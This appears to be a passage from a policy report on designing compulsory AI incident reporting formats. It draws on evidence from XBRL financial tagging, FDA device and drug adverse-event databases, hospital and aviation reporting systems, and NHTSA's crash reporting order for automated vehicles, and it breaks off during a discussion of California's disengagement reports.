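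*The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2012), an earlier version of the research, tested this explanation by comparing how much different companies responded. The results fit the explanation. The increase was larger at companies that were hard to understand from summary figures, such as those that operated in several industries or had volatile earnings. It was smaller at companies with many analysts and institutional shareholders, whose footnotes presumably already had careful readers.

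These findings do not quite rule out a simpler explanation. To tag its footnotes, a company must go through a long list of standard items, which may remind its accountants of details that others disclose. Complicated companies would find more such items. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator, since the format leads to more disclosure either way. But reminders from the list, unlike pressure from readers, would work even if nobody read the reports.

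*Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability* used difference-in-differences to study the ordinary web version of annual reports, and found that the text of the first adopters' reports became harder to read after the mandate. The effect was concentrated among smaller adopters and those that disclosed more numbers.

This partly matches the prediction that people neglect whatever a format does not capture. Companies may have put less effort into text they expected fewer people to read. But extra figures also make a footnote denser, even if its writer takes as much care as before. The free-text description in an AI incident form would face the same risk.

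### Writing for software

Software also reads the prose in company reports, mainly to judge whether its tone is positive or negative, and some investment funds trade on the results. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, investigated whether companies adjust their writing to suit the software.

The researchers first identified which companies had many machine readers. Using the SEC's download records, they counted downloads as machine downloads when a single internet address fetched reports in batches too large for a person to read. They found that companies that expected more machine downloads made their reports easier for software to process. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in expected machine downloads went with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Ordinary downloads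 had no meaningful relationship with machine readability.

This alone doesn't show that machine readers caused the change. Large technology companies, for instance, might both attract more automated downloads and produce tidier files. The publication of a word list provides stronger evidence.

Until 2011, researchers and analysts mostly measured the tone of company reports by counting words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. That year Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. It became a leading tool for software that analyzes these reports, and it let companies see which words such software would count as negative.

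Up to 2010, companies with many machine downloads and those with few followed parallel trends in their use of negative words from the new list and words from the Harvard dictionary. After 2011, companies with many machine downloads cut their use of negative words from the new list compared with the others, but made no such change with words from the Harvard dictionary.

Several features of this design support a causal interpretation. The companies did not control when the list appeared, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The Harvard words also serve as a comparison. If companies with many machine readers had just had better news to report after 2011, they should have used fewer negative words of both kinds. It is hard to see why they would avoid only the words on the new list unless they had the software in mind.

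The pattern also varied with companies' incentives. Companies that would soon need to raise money from outside investors avoided the listed words more, and companies at high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. The latter have more to lose if a court later decides that their reports hid bad news.

The practice continued after the software improved. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that processes words in context instead of counting those on a list. Cao and colleagues found that negative tone, as measured by BERT, then fell more at companies whose shareholders used AI. They identified these shareholders partly from job advertisements, because the download records stopped in 2017. Managers also adapted their speech. On calls with investors, those who expected more machine listeners sounded more positive and excited, as measured by voice-analysis software.

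None of this required fixed fields, so keeping AI incident reports in free text would not stop developers from gaming them if a regulator used software to sort them by apparent severity. Unlike most companies in 2011, developers could run a draft through a language model, perhaps the regulator's own, and revise it until the score improved.

### From accounts to AI reports

When XBRL was introduced, accounting already had agreed definitions for most items. Accounting rules determine what Harrow Pumps may count as cash, and an auditor checks the annual figure. The taxonomy's designers mainly had to name items that accountants already knew how to measure. The studies therefore show what happens when figures that are already fairly comparable become easier to collect.

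The figure of 212 people affected in the SiftHire case has neither kind of support. The retailer might count everyone the software ranked too low, only those the retailer turned down, or only those it would otherwise have hired, and no auditor checks its choice. The XBRL results probably apply best to the parts of AI reports that most resemble accounts, such as dates, system identifiers, and the version of the harness that produced a test score.

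The readers differ too. Investors can make money by studying a footnote, and they can punish a secretive company by selling its shares. Blankespoor's finding depends on companies expecting that kind of attention. California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, so much of the pressure there would have to come from the regulator. The 2019 study gives some reason to think this could work, because the types of footnote that grew suggest companies were responding to regulators as well as investors.

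Well-equipped readers would probably still benefit first, but a regulator could help the others catch up by publishing a free search tool along with the first reports.

Lawmakers could also copy the SEC's staggered timetable by applying a rule to some developers a year before others. Researchers could then separate the rule's effects from other changes in AI during that year. This would not work for the most capable models, because too few companies make them for a comparison to mean much. It could work for high-risk systems, which have many more providers. The EU may have created a small experiment of this kind by accident, since its postponed rules will cover sensitive uses eight months before regulated products. But the two groups of providers make very different things, and eight months is a short time to compare them.

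## What audits of mandated financial and safety data find

Researchers and SEC staff have directly checked the accuracy of XBRL-tagged figures, a question that the studies of XBRL's market effects leave unanswered. Other researchers have audited the coded medical device reports that US law requires. Drug, hospital and aviation authorities have used fixed formats for many years. In these systems, software removes some kinds of error quickly, while others persist for decades.

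### Errors in company accounts

*Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) examined the first filings by the about 400 large companies that began tagging their financial data in 2009. In a quarter of the filings, at least one total differed from the sum of its parts.

The main cause was confusion over plus and minus signs. Accountants often print deductions in brackets, so Harrow Pumps might show an operating profit of 100, interest of (30) and a pre-tax profit of 70. The taxonomy already treats interest as an amount to subtract, so the company should tag it as 30. If someone copies the brackets as a minus sign, the sum goes wrong:

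```
correct tag:      100 − 30    = 70
copied brackets:  100 − (−30) = 130
```

Software can find this error without any knowledge of the company, because the stated total of 70 is in the same file.

XBRL US, which supports the XBRL standard in the United States, set up a committee to write rules that check company filings for errors. The first rules took effect in January 2016 and detect incorrect negative values, inconsistent figures and wrong dates. XBRL US (2016) reported that errors in the first quarter of 2016 were down 70% from a year earlier among larger companies and 60% among smaller ones. There was no comparison group, and the count covers only errors that the rules can detect. But the rules probably caused most of the drop, since it was so large and came so soon after they took effect.

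Around 2020 the committee still found at least one error in 34% of recent filings, according to XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*. That percentage makes the data sound worse than it is, because a filing can contain thousands of tagged figures and a filing with a single error counts toward the 34%. For someone who downloads one figure for every listed company, the share of wrong figures matters more than the share of filings with errors.

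Scaling errors are harder to catch. XBRL US (2025) reported that SEC staff found a company whose 2024 annual report gave its public float as $78 million in the readable text but $78 in the tagged data. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) had described the same kind of mistake after another company tagged $800 million as $8 billion.

Inline XBRL did not solve this problem, because it stores the printed number and its multiplier separately:

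```xml
$<ix:nonFraction name="dei:EntityPublicFloat"
    contextRef="AsOf_2024-06-28" unitRef="USD"
    decimals="-6" scale="6">78</ix:nonFraction> million
```

With a scale of 6, software multiplies 78 by a million. If the company leaves out the scale, the page still shows "$78 million" but the data contain $78. A rule could reject $78, since no listed company is that small, but not $8 billion, which is an ordinary size for a large company.

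Checking that a total equals the sum of its parts does not reveal an error of scale that affects all the figures equally. Pinnacle Financial Partners, a bank, reported dozens of figures at 1,000 times their true size, according to Fortune's *One step backward for corporate accountability* (2014).

Some comparisons fail for lack of data. Williams (2015) tried to extract 70 accounting items from a sample of XBRL filings to predict companies' earnings, but too many of the items were missing for the method to work. An item may be missing even if the company followed the rules, because the company had nothing to report, combined the item with another, or used a custom tag.

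### Why companies invent tags

The SEC allows a custom tag only if no suitable standard tag exists, so a company can't create one just because it prefers different wording. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) gives the example of a company that calls its gross profit "gross margin". The two terms mean the same thing, so the company must use the standard tag.

At first, companies often broke this rule. In a set of filings from April 2009 to June 2010, *Flex or Break?* found that 40% of custom tags duplicated a standard one. Another 21% combined or split standard items, and 30% represented new concepts, though many of these were only variants of existing items.

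Combining items usually does more damage than splitting them. If Harrow Pumps splits its cash into "cash in Europe" and "cash elsewhere", an analyst who understands the tags can add the two. But if it reports "cash and short-term loans to customers" as one figure, nobody can tell from it how much is cash.

By 2013 the largest companies were using fewer custom tags each year, but smaller companies were not. The smaller companies' average rate was almost twice as high, although their accounts should generally be simpler. SEC staff looked closely at companies where more than half of the tags were custom, and 96% of these were smaller companies. The few large ones usually had good reasons for their custom tags, and many had adapted the definition of a similar standard tag to show how their item differed. Smaller companies had often overlooked a standard tag that would have fitted.

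Among the smaller companies with very high rates, 64% used the same three outside firms to prepare their filings. The tagging software, or the people who ran it, probably created many of the tags, since neither an unusual business nor a wish to hide bad news explains this pattern well. Knowing what share of all small companies used those three firms would help, because the 64% would mean little if the overall share were the same.

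Later figures support the explanation. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP – XBRL Custom Tags Trend for 2022-2024* (2024) reports that "smaller reporting companies" had an average custom tag rate of 16% in 2018, slightly below the 18% of the largest filers. The SEC had changed how it grouped companies since 2013, but if the gap had come from real differences between small and large businesses, it probably would not have closed so fast.

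The overall rate has barely changed. The figures below come from SEC analyses, as reported by Compliance Week for 2014 and 2016 and by XBRL US (2025) for 2023 and 2024.

| Year of filing | Average share of tags that were custom |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 19% |
| 2018 | 18% |
| 2019 | 17% |
| 2020 | 19% to 21%, depending on the type of company |
| 2023 | 18% |
| 2024 | 17% |

Even this series is not fully comparable across years. Up to 2020 the SEC excluded text tags from its count, but its notes for later years no longer list them among the exclusions. Still, about one tag in six was custom in 2024, fifteen years after the mandate began and despite annual updates to the taxonomy. The maintainers of an AI taxonomy should expect cases that do not fit to keep appearing well after the first few years.

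It is less clear whether companies use custom tags to avoid comparison. Fortune published an opinion piece in 2014 suggesting that they do, and researchers have since looked for evidence in several ways.

*Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags in their annual reports. This suggests carelessness at least as much as concealment. Companies that used many custom tags also received more SEC letters questioning their disclosures, and they used fewer custom tags afterwards.

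Lim, Richardson and Smith, in *Does XBRL Tagging Indicate Disclosure Quality?*, used share prices to assess disclosure quality. After companies filed reports with many custom tags, their shares moved less closely with the rest of the market, which the researchers interpret as a sign of poorer disclosure. But a share price might also diverge from the market because investors learned something specific to that company from the report, which would be a sign of good disclosure.

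*Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion*, by contrast, found that analysts made smaller forecasting errors and disagreed less when companies used more custom tags. The benefit came from tags in the footnotes, while custom tags in the main financial statements went with slightly larger errors. This makes sense because the main statements contain items that nearly every company has, such as revenue and cash, while the footnotes describe particular loans, leases and lawsuits.

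None of these studies directly tests whether custom tags cluster around bad results, so deliberate avoidance remains possible, but the evidence better supports a mixture of real differences and poor work. FEI Daily's *Measuring Accounting Disclosure Complexity with XBRL* describes research consistent with this view. Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash used the number of tags and custom tags to measure how complex a company's accounting is, and found that more complex accounting was also of lower quality.

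The contrast between footnotes and main statements suggests that a format for AI incident reports could prohibit custom values in a few core fields that apply to every incident, such as the date and the system's identifier, but allow them where reporters describe the particular harm.

### Deaths filed under other headings

US law requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which also accepts voluntary reports from doctors and patients. Each report has coded fields, including the device, the date and the type of event. It also has two free-text fields, one for what happened and one for the manufacturer's comments, according to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*.

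The reporter classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury, a death or "other". The correct code is "death" if the device might have contributed to the patient's death or if the cause of death is unknown. Death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report.

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, checked the codes against the descriptions. They used a program to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms that suggest a death, such as "patient expired". They then read a random sample of 1,000 reports coded as something other than death, and further reports selected by the terms they contained.

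In 23% of the reports with other codes, the patient had died. Their totals follow from that figure (about 22.7% before rounding):

```
reports the program flagged                     290,141
of which the reporter coded as deaths           151,145
flagged reports with another code or none       138,996
estimated deaths among these (22.7%)             31,552
share of all deaths: 31,552 / (151,145 + 31,552) = 17%
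```

About one death in six was therefore reported outside the category that the FDA routinely reviews in full. These reports could all pass validation because "injury" and "malfunction" are permitted values.

The true number of wrong codes could be higher than 31,552, because the program could not find deaths that the description left out or expressed in unexpected words. It could also be lower, because some patients may have died of causes clearly unrelated to the device, in which case another code was correct. The study also can't show why reporters chose the codes. A manufacturer might choose "injury" to avoid review, or a clerk might choose it because the patient was injured first and died later.

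Earlier research found a similar rate for the MitraClip, an implant that repairs a leaking heart valve. Reporters had coded 97 of 392 deaths (24.7%) as injuries or malfunctions, according to Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter*.

The MitraClip study also criticised "hidden" reports. Until 2019 the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems, called alternative summary reports, and kept them out of its public database, MAUDE. Comparisons of two products in MAUDE could have been wrong if only one was covered by summary reports, even if both manufacturers had coded every public report correctly. California's confidential AI incident reports raise a similar problem. Outsiders need to know which kinds of report are missing from the published totals.

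### Reports on AI-enabled devices

MAUDE already contains reports on AI systems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. It compared how often four fields lacked information in these reports and in reports on medical devices generally.

| Field | Missing, AI-enabled devices | Missing, devices generally |
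|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be an error. Babic and colleagues count 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", which together come to 65% of 943, still well above 43%.

AI itself may have little to do with the difference. Two products account for 63% of the reports: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, and Dario, a blood glucose monitor that people use at home with a phone app. Home users are harder to follow up with than hospitals. The manufacturer noted that one user had refused to troubleshoot the device with its staff, and another user never replied. The same problem would affect reports on chatbots, since most of their users are also members of the public.

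The event codes were unreliable here too. Only two of the 943 reports were coded as deaths, both for the Dario monitor, and neither description linked the death to the device. In one, a husband reported his wife's death and mentioned her many health complications, but did not suggest the monitor was involved. Babic and colleagues consider both codes wrong.

The second case is debatable. Babic and colleagues say the rule covers deaths that the reporter thinks the device caused or may have caused. Lalani and colleagues add deaths from unknown causes, and on that reading a cautious manufacturer could reasonably have chosen "death". Reporters have probably interpreted the category differently too, since these two groups of auditors describe it differently.

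A more basic problem is that the categories date from an era of hardware. A developer might train a scan-reading tool mostly on young adults, and a hospital might then use it on older patients, for whom it misses more tumours. The software would run normally and return a result for every scan, and no single doctor would notice a fault. Babic and colleagues argue that the usual idea of a "malfunction" does not cover this kind of failure, or a system that performs well overall but badly for one racial group.

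The detailed codes for device problems do not separate AI failures well either. They have 27 top-level categories, and the software category covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains.

Adding a code for biased performance would help only a little, because the person who fills in the form may not know that it applies. A doctor who reports one missed tumour cannot tell whether the tool misses more tumours in older patients than in younger ones. That requires comparing results across many patients. An incident format for such systems therefore needs a link to performance data, and a regulator needs to know how often people use the system. MAUDE lacks usage figures, so Babic and colleagues could not say whether the two products with the most reports were worse than others or had more conscientious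 manufacturers.

### Medicines: a vocabulary with five levels

Drug companies report suspected side effects in a format called E2B, which regulators and industry developed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). A valid report needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Other fields cover doses, dates, test results, the outcome and a narrative.

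Reporters code the reaction in MedDRA, a medical vocabulary with more than 80,000 terms at its most detailed level. Each term belongs to broader groups:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Feeling queasy |
| Preferred term | Nausea |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders |

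The hierarchy lets a reporter choose a term close to the patient's own words, while an analyst can count cases at whatever level suits the question. The OECD's list of AI harms has only one level, so a reporter must file "the tool rejected everyone with a foreign diploma" under a heading as broad as human rights.

With so many terms, coders can also record similar cases differently. One may record a patient's jaundice, another the abnormal blood test and a third the liver disease that caused both. An analyst who searches for only one of these terms will miss the other reports, so MedDRA's maintainers publish standard groups of terms for searches. An AI taxonomy with many detailed categories would need similar groups.

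US reports of drug side effects go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Manufacturers must report, but doctors and patients mostly report voluntarily, so many side effects never reach the database. The FDA warns that FAERS contains duplicate and incomplete reports, and that it cannot be used to calculate how common a side effect is. A drug with twice as many reports as another may have twice as many users, or may have been in the news.

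Duplicates persist even though E2B has a field for a worldwide case number. The number helps identify duplicates when one company sends a report to several regulators. It does not help when a patient contacts the manufacturer and her doctor separately contacts the FDA, because neither knows the other's number. The three reports that a retailer, an applicant and a newspaper reader might file about SiftHire would have the same problem, even if the form had a field for an incident number.

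The newer version of the format, E2B(R3), improves two fields that are also a problem in AI formats. A reporter can state why a value is missing, for example because the patient did not know it or privacy rules prevent its release. The reporter also rates the seriousness of each reaction separately. Under the older version, seriousness applied to the whole case, so a mild rash reported alongside a heart attack could appear in a table of serious reactions. European regulators have required the new version since 2022, while the FDA began to accept it in 2024, so some companies have had to maintain both.

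### Hospitals: a common form that few have to use

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes the Common Formats, a set of definitions and forms for reporting patient safety incidents, near misses and unsafe conditions. The forms include extra questions for particular events, such as falls and medication errors. Participating hospitals send reports to patient safety organisations, which can pass the data to a national database without identifying details.

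Participation is voluntary, which limits what the database can show. Dixon and Frase (2024) point out in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that the agency says the database "does not contain a representative sample of patient safety concerns". Their comparison of the programme's 103 "registered providers" with the 6,129 hospitals in the United States is probably misleading, because the 103 seem to be patient safety organisations, each of which may collect reports from many hospitals.

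Dixon and Frase offer better evidence from New York, where hospitals had to report adverse events to the state. The state's system recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a voluntary national system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from New York.

The compulsory system collected about 63 times as many reports, but part of the difference must come from definitions, because the Joint Commission asked only about events that led to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. To isolate the effect of making reporting compulsory, a researcher would have to count only the New York events that met the same definition.

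New York also used its data to change practice, introducing procedures in 2001 to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Reported cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, the fall could easily be chance, and fewer reports do not always mean fewer mistakes. A more modest conclusion is that compulsory reporting gave the state enough cases of a rare error to notice a pattern.

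Data collected under a shared standard may not be comparable if each authority can edit the standard. More than half of US states have based compulsory reporting on a list of serious events from the National Quality Forum, a non-profit organisation. Some states use the list as written, while others add, remove or redefine events. Dixon and Frase conclude that these differences make it hard to compile national figures. The OECD expects countries to adapt its AI framework in much the same way.

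### Aviation: codes and a compulsory narrative

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, maintains a taxonomy called ADREP for accidents and incidents. European authorities use it in ECCAIRS, a shared system for collecting and exchanging occurrence reports. ADREP has categories for events such as bird strikes, engine failures and aircraft that leave the runway, and an occurrence can be assigned more than one category.

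Suppose an aircraft hits a flock of birds during take-off, loses power in one engine and runs off the end of the runway while the crew tries to stop. The categories for bird strikes, engine failures and runway excursions all apply, and an analyst can find the case by searching for any of them. If the form accepted only one value, as ETSI's annex does for types of harm, searches for the other two would miss it. But the categories do not show why the crew tried to stop so late. The crew may have followed a poor procedure, misread an instrument or reacted slowly, and each cause would need a different remedy.

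The EU's 2014 regulation on occurrence reporting makes the narrative a mandatory field, alongside the date, location and categories. It also requires organisations and authorities to check the quality of their data, in particular whether database records agree with the information first collected. This check is useful because several people often handle a report. A pilot describes the event, an airline's safety office codes it and an authority may code it again, with a chance of error at each step.

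The completeness of the data varies by type of event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach US databases, although reporting is largely voluntary. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had also filed.

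The figure shows that voluntary reporting can work well, but bird strikes are unusually easy to report. They often leave feathers or dents, several people may notice them, and the crew is seldom to blame. A delivery robot crash would share most of these features, while bad medical advice from a chatbot in a private conversation would share none.

### What each kind of check can catch

Checks differ in what they compare a value with.

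| Check | Compares a value with | Error it can catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The schema | Text in a date field | A valid but wrong date |
| Arithmetic | Other figures in the record | Interest with the wrong sign | All figures 1,000 times too large |
| Plausibility | Typical values | A public float of $78 | A float of $8 billion instead of $800 million |
| Page against data | The version for human readers | A float of $8 billion instead of $800 million | The same mistake in both |
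| Code against narrative | The description | A death coded as an injury | A death that the description leaves out |
| Outside evidence | Hospital records or system logs | A death that the description leaves out | Events that left no record |

Software can run the format, arithmetic and plausibility checks on the coded fields alone, and companies can run these checks too. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2025) notes that free validation rules let companies find certain technical errors before they file, which saves both sides time.

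An authority can be strict where software can work out the right answer. XBRL US (2026) reported that in March 2026 the SEC began suspending filings with incorrect or incomplete filing-fee data, for which it had previously only issued a warning. The fee is calculated from a published rate, so there is little to dispute.

No formula can determine the right category of harm, and requiring an answer does not guarantee useful data. In the reports on AI-enabled devices, 61% of the entries for the event's location read "No information" and the other 39% were blank, so regulators cannot learn from them where AI devices fail. A form should not accept "unknown" in a field that a company can certainly complete, such as the version of its own system.

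Narratives are needed partly because they give a second account of the same event. Lalani and colleagues found the misfiled deaths only because reporters had described them in words. If the FDA had replaced the descriptions with more boxes, the wrong codes would have remained, and finding them would have required going back to the hospitals.

A written description can also show how informative a code is. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents*, an audit of MAUDE reports on products such as those that apply heat to the body, found that records coded as deaths covered very different situations, including allegations about house fires, which could be told apart only by reading the narratives. The audit also shows a weakness of relying on text, since a single reviewer corrected the codes and nobody independently checked the corrections.

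A reporting form could make some of these comparisons before it accepts a report. If the description in a report coded "injury" contained "passed away", the form could ask the reporter to confirm or explain the code. Lalani and colleagues' results suggest that this simple word search would raise about three false alarms for every real death. That might be acceptable if reporters can dismiss each one in a few seconds, but not if a regulator's staff must read them all.

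A provider that filed the SiftHire case as damage to property could be prompted in the same way to explain why its description mentions rejected job applicants. Companies would probably learn which words trigger the prompt, and some would avoid them, as they did with the published list of negative words after 2011. The authority would therefore still have to compare a sample of reports with the providers' logs and complaints from the people affected.

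## AI incident reports already required: automated vehicles and the first frontier-model filings

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Companies report on a form with fixed fields and face large fines if they fail to file, and most of each report becomes public. The order is probably the closest existing equivalent to the proposed compulsory formats for AI incident reports. Developers of frontier AI models have had comparable duties for a much shorter time, and almost nothing about their filings is public.

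### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, is meant to do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must pay full attention at all times. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), names the companies that must report, including carmakers such as Ford and Ferrari, the parts supplier Bosch and the chip maker Nvidia. Private owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

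A crash can be reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Without this window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. A crash can also count when the vehicle itself hits nothing, for example if a robotaxi brakes sharply, two cars behind it collide, and someone alleges that the braking contributed.

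Whether and when the company must report then depends on the result of the crash:

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
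| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

The totals for the two kinds of system are therefore not comparable. A crash that does $5,000 of damage but injures nobody and sets off no air bags goes into the ADS data, while the same crash with a Level 2 system may go unrecorded. The last two rows also skew the data on minor crashes. A crash is reported if a robotaxi scrapes a parked car and does $600 of damage, but not if another driver scrapes a robotaxi and does the same damage. An estimate from these files of how often robotaxis hit other vehicles, as opposed to being hit, would be too high.

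The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice, and the company must report even if it has not verified the account or disagrees with it. Failing to report on time, fully and truthfully can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

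These rules date from June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025). The 2025 amendment also introduced the $1,000 threshold and ended the monthly reports that companies had to file even when nothing had happened. If several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, only one now has to report, unless another has materially different information.

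Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amendment for dropping some reports without doing much about companies that under-report. The amendment also makes trends harder to interpret, because the new threshold and the end of duplicate reporting would account for part of any fall in ADS crash reports after June 2025. NHTSA keeps the older reports in a separate archive because they have different fields.

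The current order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA has since proposed extending the data collection for another three years, with some modifications, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the proposal.

### From rows in a file to crashes on the road

Companies complete the form in a web portal, which shows different fields for five-day and monthly reports. They must complete every field that applies, whereas the OECD framework requires only seven of its 29 fields. The NHTSA fields include the vehicle's make, model, year and identification number (VIN), the type of road, the object the vehicle hit, the worst injury, the vehicle's movement before the crash, whether the police investigated, and a narrative. A first report may still contain many unknowns, because the company has to file before it has all the facts and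 doesn't have to look for more. If the company receives new information after a five-day report, it must send an updated version.

NHTSA publishes the reports each month as CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open. One file covers ADS, another covers Level 2 systems, and a third holds reports that do not identify the system type. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the current files cover reports from 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026.

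The agency adds five fields of its own: a report number, a version number, the date of submission, and two codes that show when several reports concern the same incident or the same vehicle. The incident code is what the OECD framework lacks. An invented extract shows why it matters:

| Report | Version | Filed by | Incident code | Worst injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | Robotaxi operator | A | Unknown |
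| 101 | 2 | Robotaxi operator | A | Minor |
| 102 | 1 | Robotaxi operator | B | None |
| 201 | 1 | Software supplier | B | Minor |
| 202 | 1 | Software supplier | Blank | None |

The extract has five rows but only four reports, because the second row updates the first. Reports 102 and 201 describe the same crash, since they share code B. Report 202 has no code because the supplier mistyped the VIN, so it could describe a third crash or repeat one of the others. The five rows represent two or three crashes. The two companies also disagree about the injury in crash B, so a chart of crashes by injury would count it twice.

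NHTSA shows running totals in an online dashboard and warns that, for this reason, some of its charts add up to more than the number of crashes. The dashboard also leaves out reports whose latest version lists the system type as "Unknown, see Narrative". Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an ADS or the reverse, even though the order defines both using a published engineering standard. NHTSA is still working with the companies to correct these errors.

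Some cases are hard to interpret even when they are labeled correctly. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new ADS crash reports from Tesla, one of them classed as a remote operator collision. A person may have been controlling that car remotely when it crashed. The case still belongs in the ADS file if the system was engaged during the 30 seconds before the crash, but an analyst studying how well the software drives might reasonably exclude it.

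Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA ruled in advance that nothing else on the form could be a business secret, because police reports and public crash databases already reveal that kind of information. To protect privacy, NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the VIN.

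Although there are only three exceptions, they limit what outsiders can learn from the reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether crashes rose after a software update if the version is withheld, and they need the narrative to check the coded fields against a description. Researchers found misfiled deaths in medical device reports by making that kind of comparison. NHTSA reduces the loss by requiring a company to mark the passages in the narrative that it considers secret and to justify its request for confidentiality. A notice replaces those passages in the public version, so readers can tell that something is missing.

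### Why the regulator warns against ranking companies

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose two invented robotaxi fleets report these crashes in a year:

| | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 50 | 50 million | 1 |
| Fleet B | 10 | 5 million | 2 |

Fleet B crashes twice as often per mile, but NHTSA's files would contain only the first column of figures, which makes Fleet A look five times as dangerous.

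Even the rates are somewhat uncertain, because Fleet B had only ten crashes. If both fleets were equally safe, Fleet B would average about 5.5 of the 60 crashes, since it drove one eleventh of the miles. It would have ten or more by chance about 4% of the time. Fleet B is therefore probably more dangerous, but another year of data could shrink the gap considerably.

Even with mileage data, comparisons between companies would not be fair, because companies differ in what share of their crashes they know about. Robotaxis carry many sensors and usually send data to their operator at once. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner complains, perhaps weeks later and without mentioning that the system was on. NHTSA points out that a manufacturer with better data collection could file more reports simply because it knows about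 more crashes. If two carmakers have the same true crash rate, but one learns of 90% of its reportable crashes and the other 30%, the first will appear three times as dangerous.

Unfortunately, this makes a carmaker that installs better crash-detection equipment look worse in the public files than one that chooses not to. The order penalises companies that hide crashes they know about, but it does not require them to find out about others.

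Driving conditions also matter. A fleet working in a crowded city centre will meet more cyclists and double-parked vans per mile than one carrying freight on motorways. The public files describe the road where each crash happened, but not the roads where vehicles drove without crashing.

Some operators publish their own mileage, which outsiders can combine with NHTSA's crash reports to calculate crash rates, though critics can fairly ask which miles the company counted. Comparing these rates with those of human drivers is also difficult because many drivers never report a dented bumper, while a robotaxi operator must report one that costs more than $1,000 to repair. Comparing all reported crashes therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Comparing only severe crashes, such as those that set off an air bag, is fairer because human drivers can less easily leave them unreported. But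 severe crashes are rare, so a reliable comparison requires many more miles.

The order is still useful despite these limits, because NHTSA uses the reports mainly to pick out crashes to examine more closely. A single report can be enough for it to inspect the vehicle, demand more information, open a defect investigation or seek a recall. When NHTSA published the first batch, it called the data important but "not comprehensive". A field for mileage would be easy to add, since any fleet operator has the figure. Unequal knowledge of crashes is harder to fix, because that would require changes to the vehicles.

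### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how many miles their cars had driven autonomously and how many "disengagements" had occurred. Journalists used these figures to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

Companies had to report a disengagement if the technology failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The second condition caused most of the dispute, because each company decided for itself when safety required this. For example, a driver might take over as a precaution when the car approaches a double-parked van. One company might report this, while another might replay the scene in a simulator, conclude that the car would have stopped in time, and not report it.

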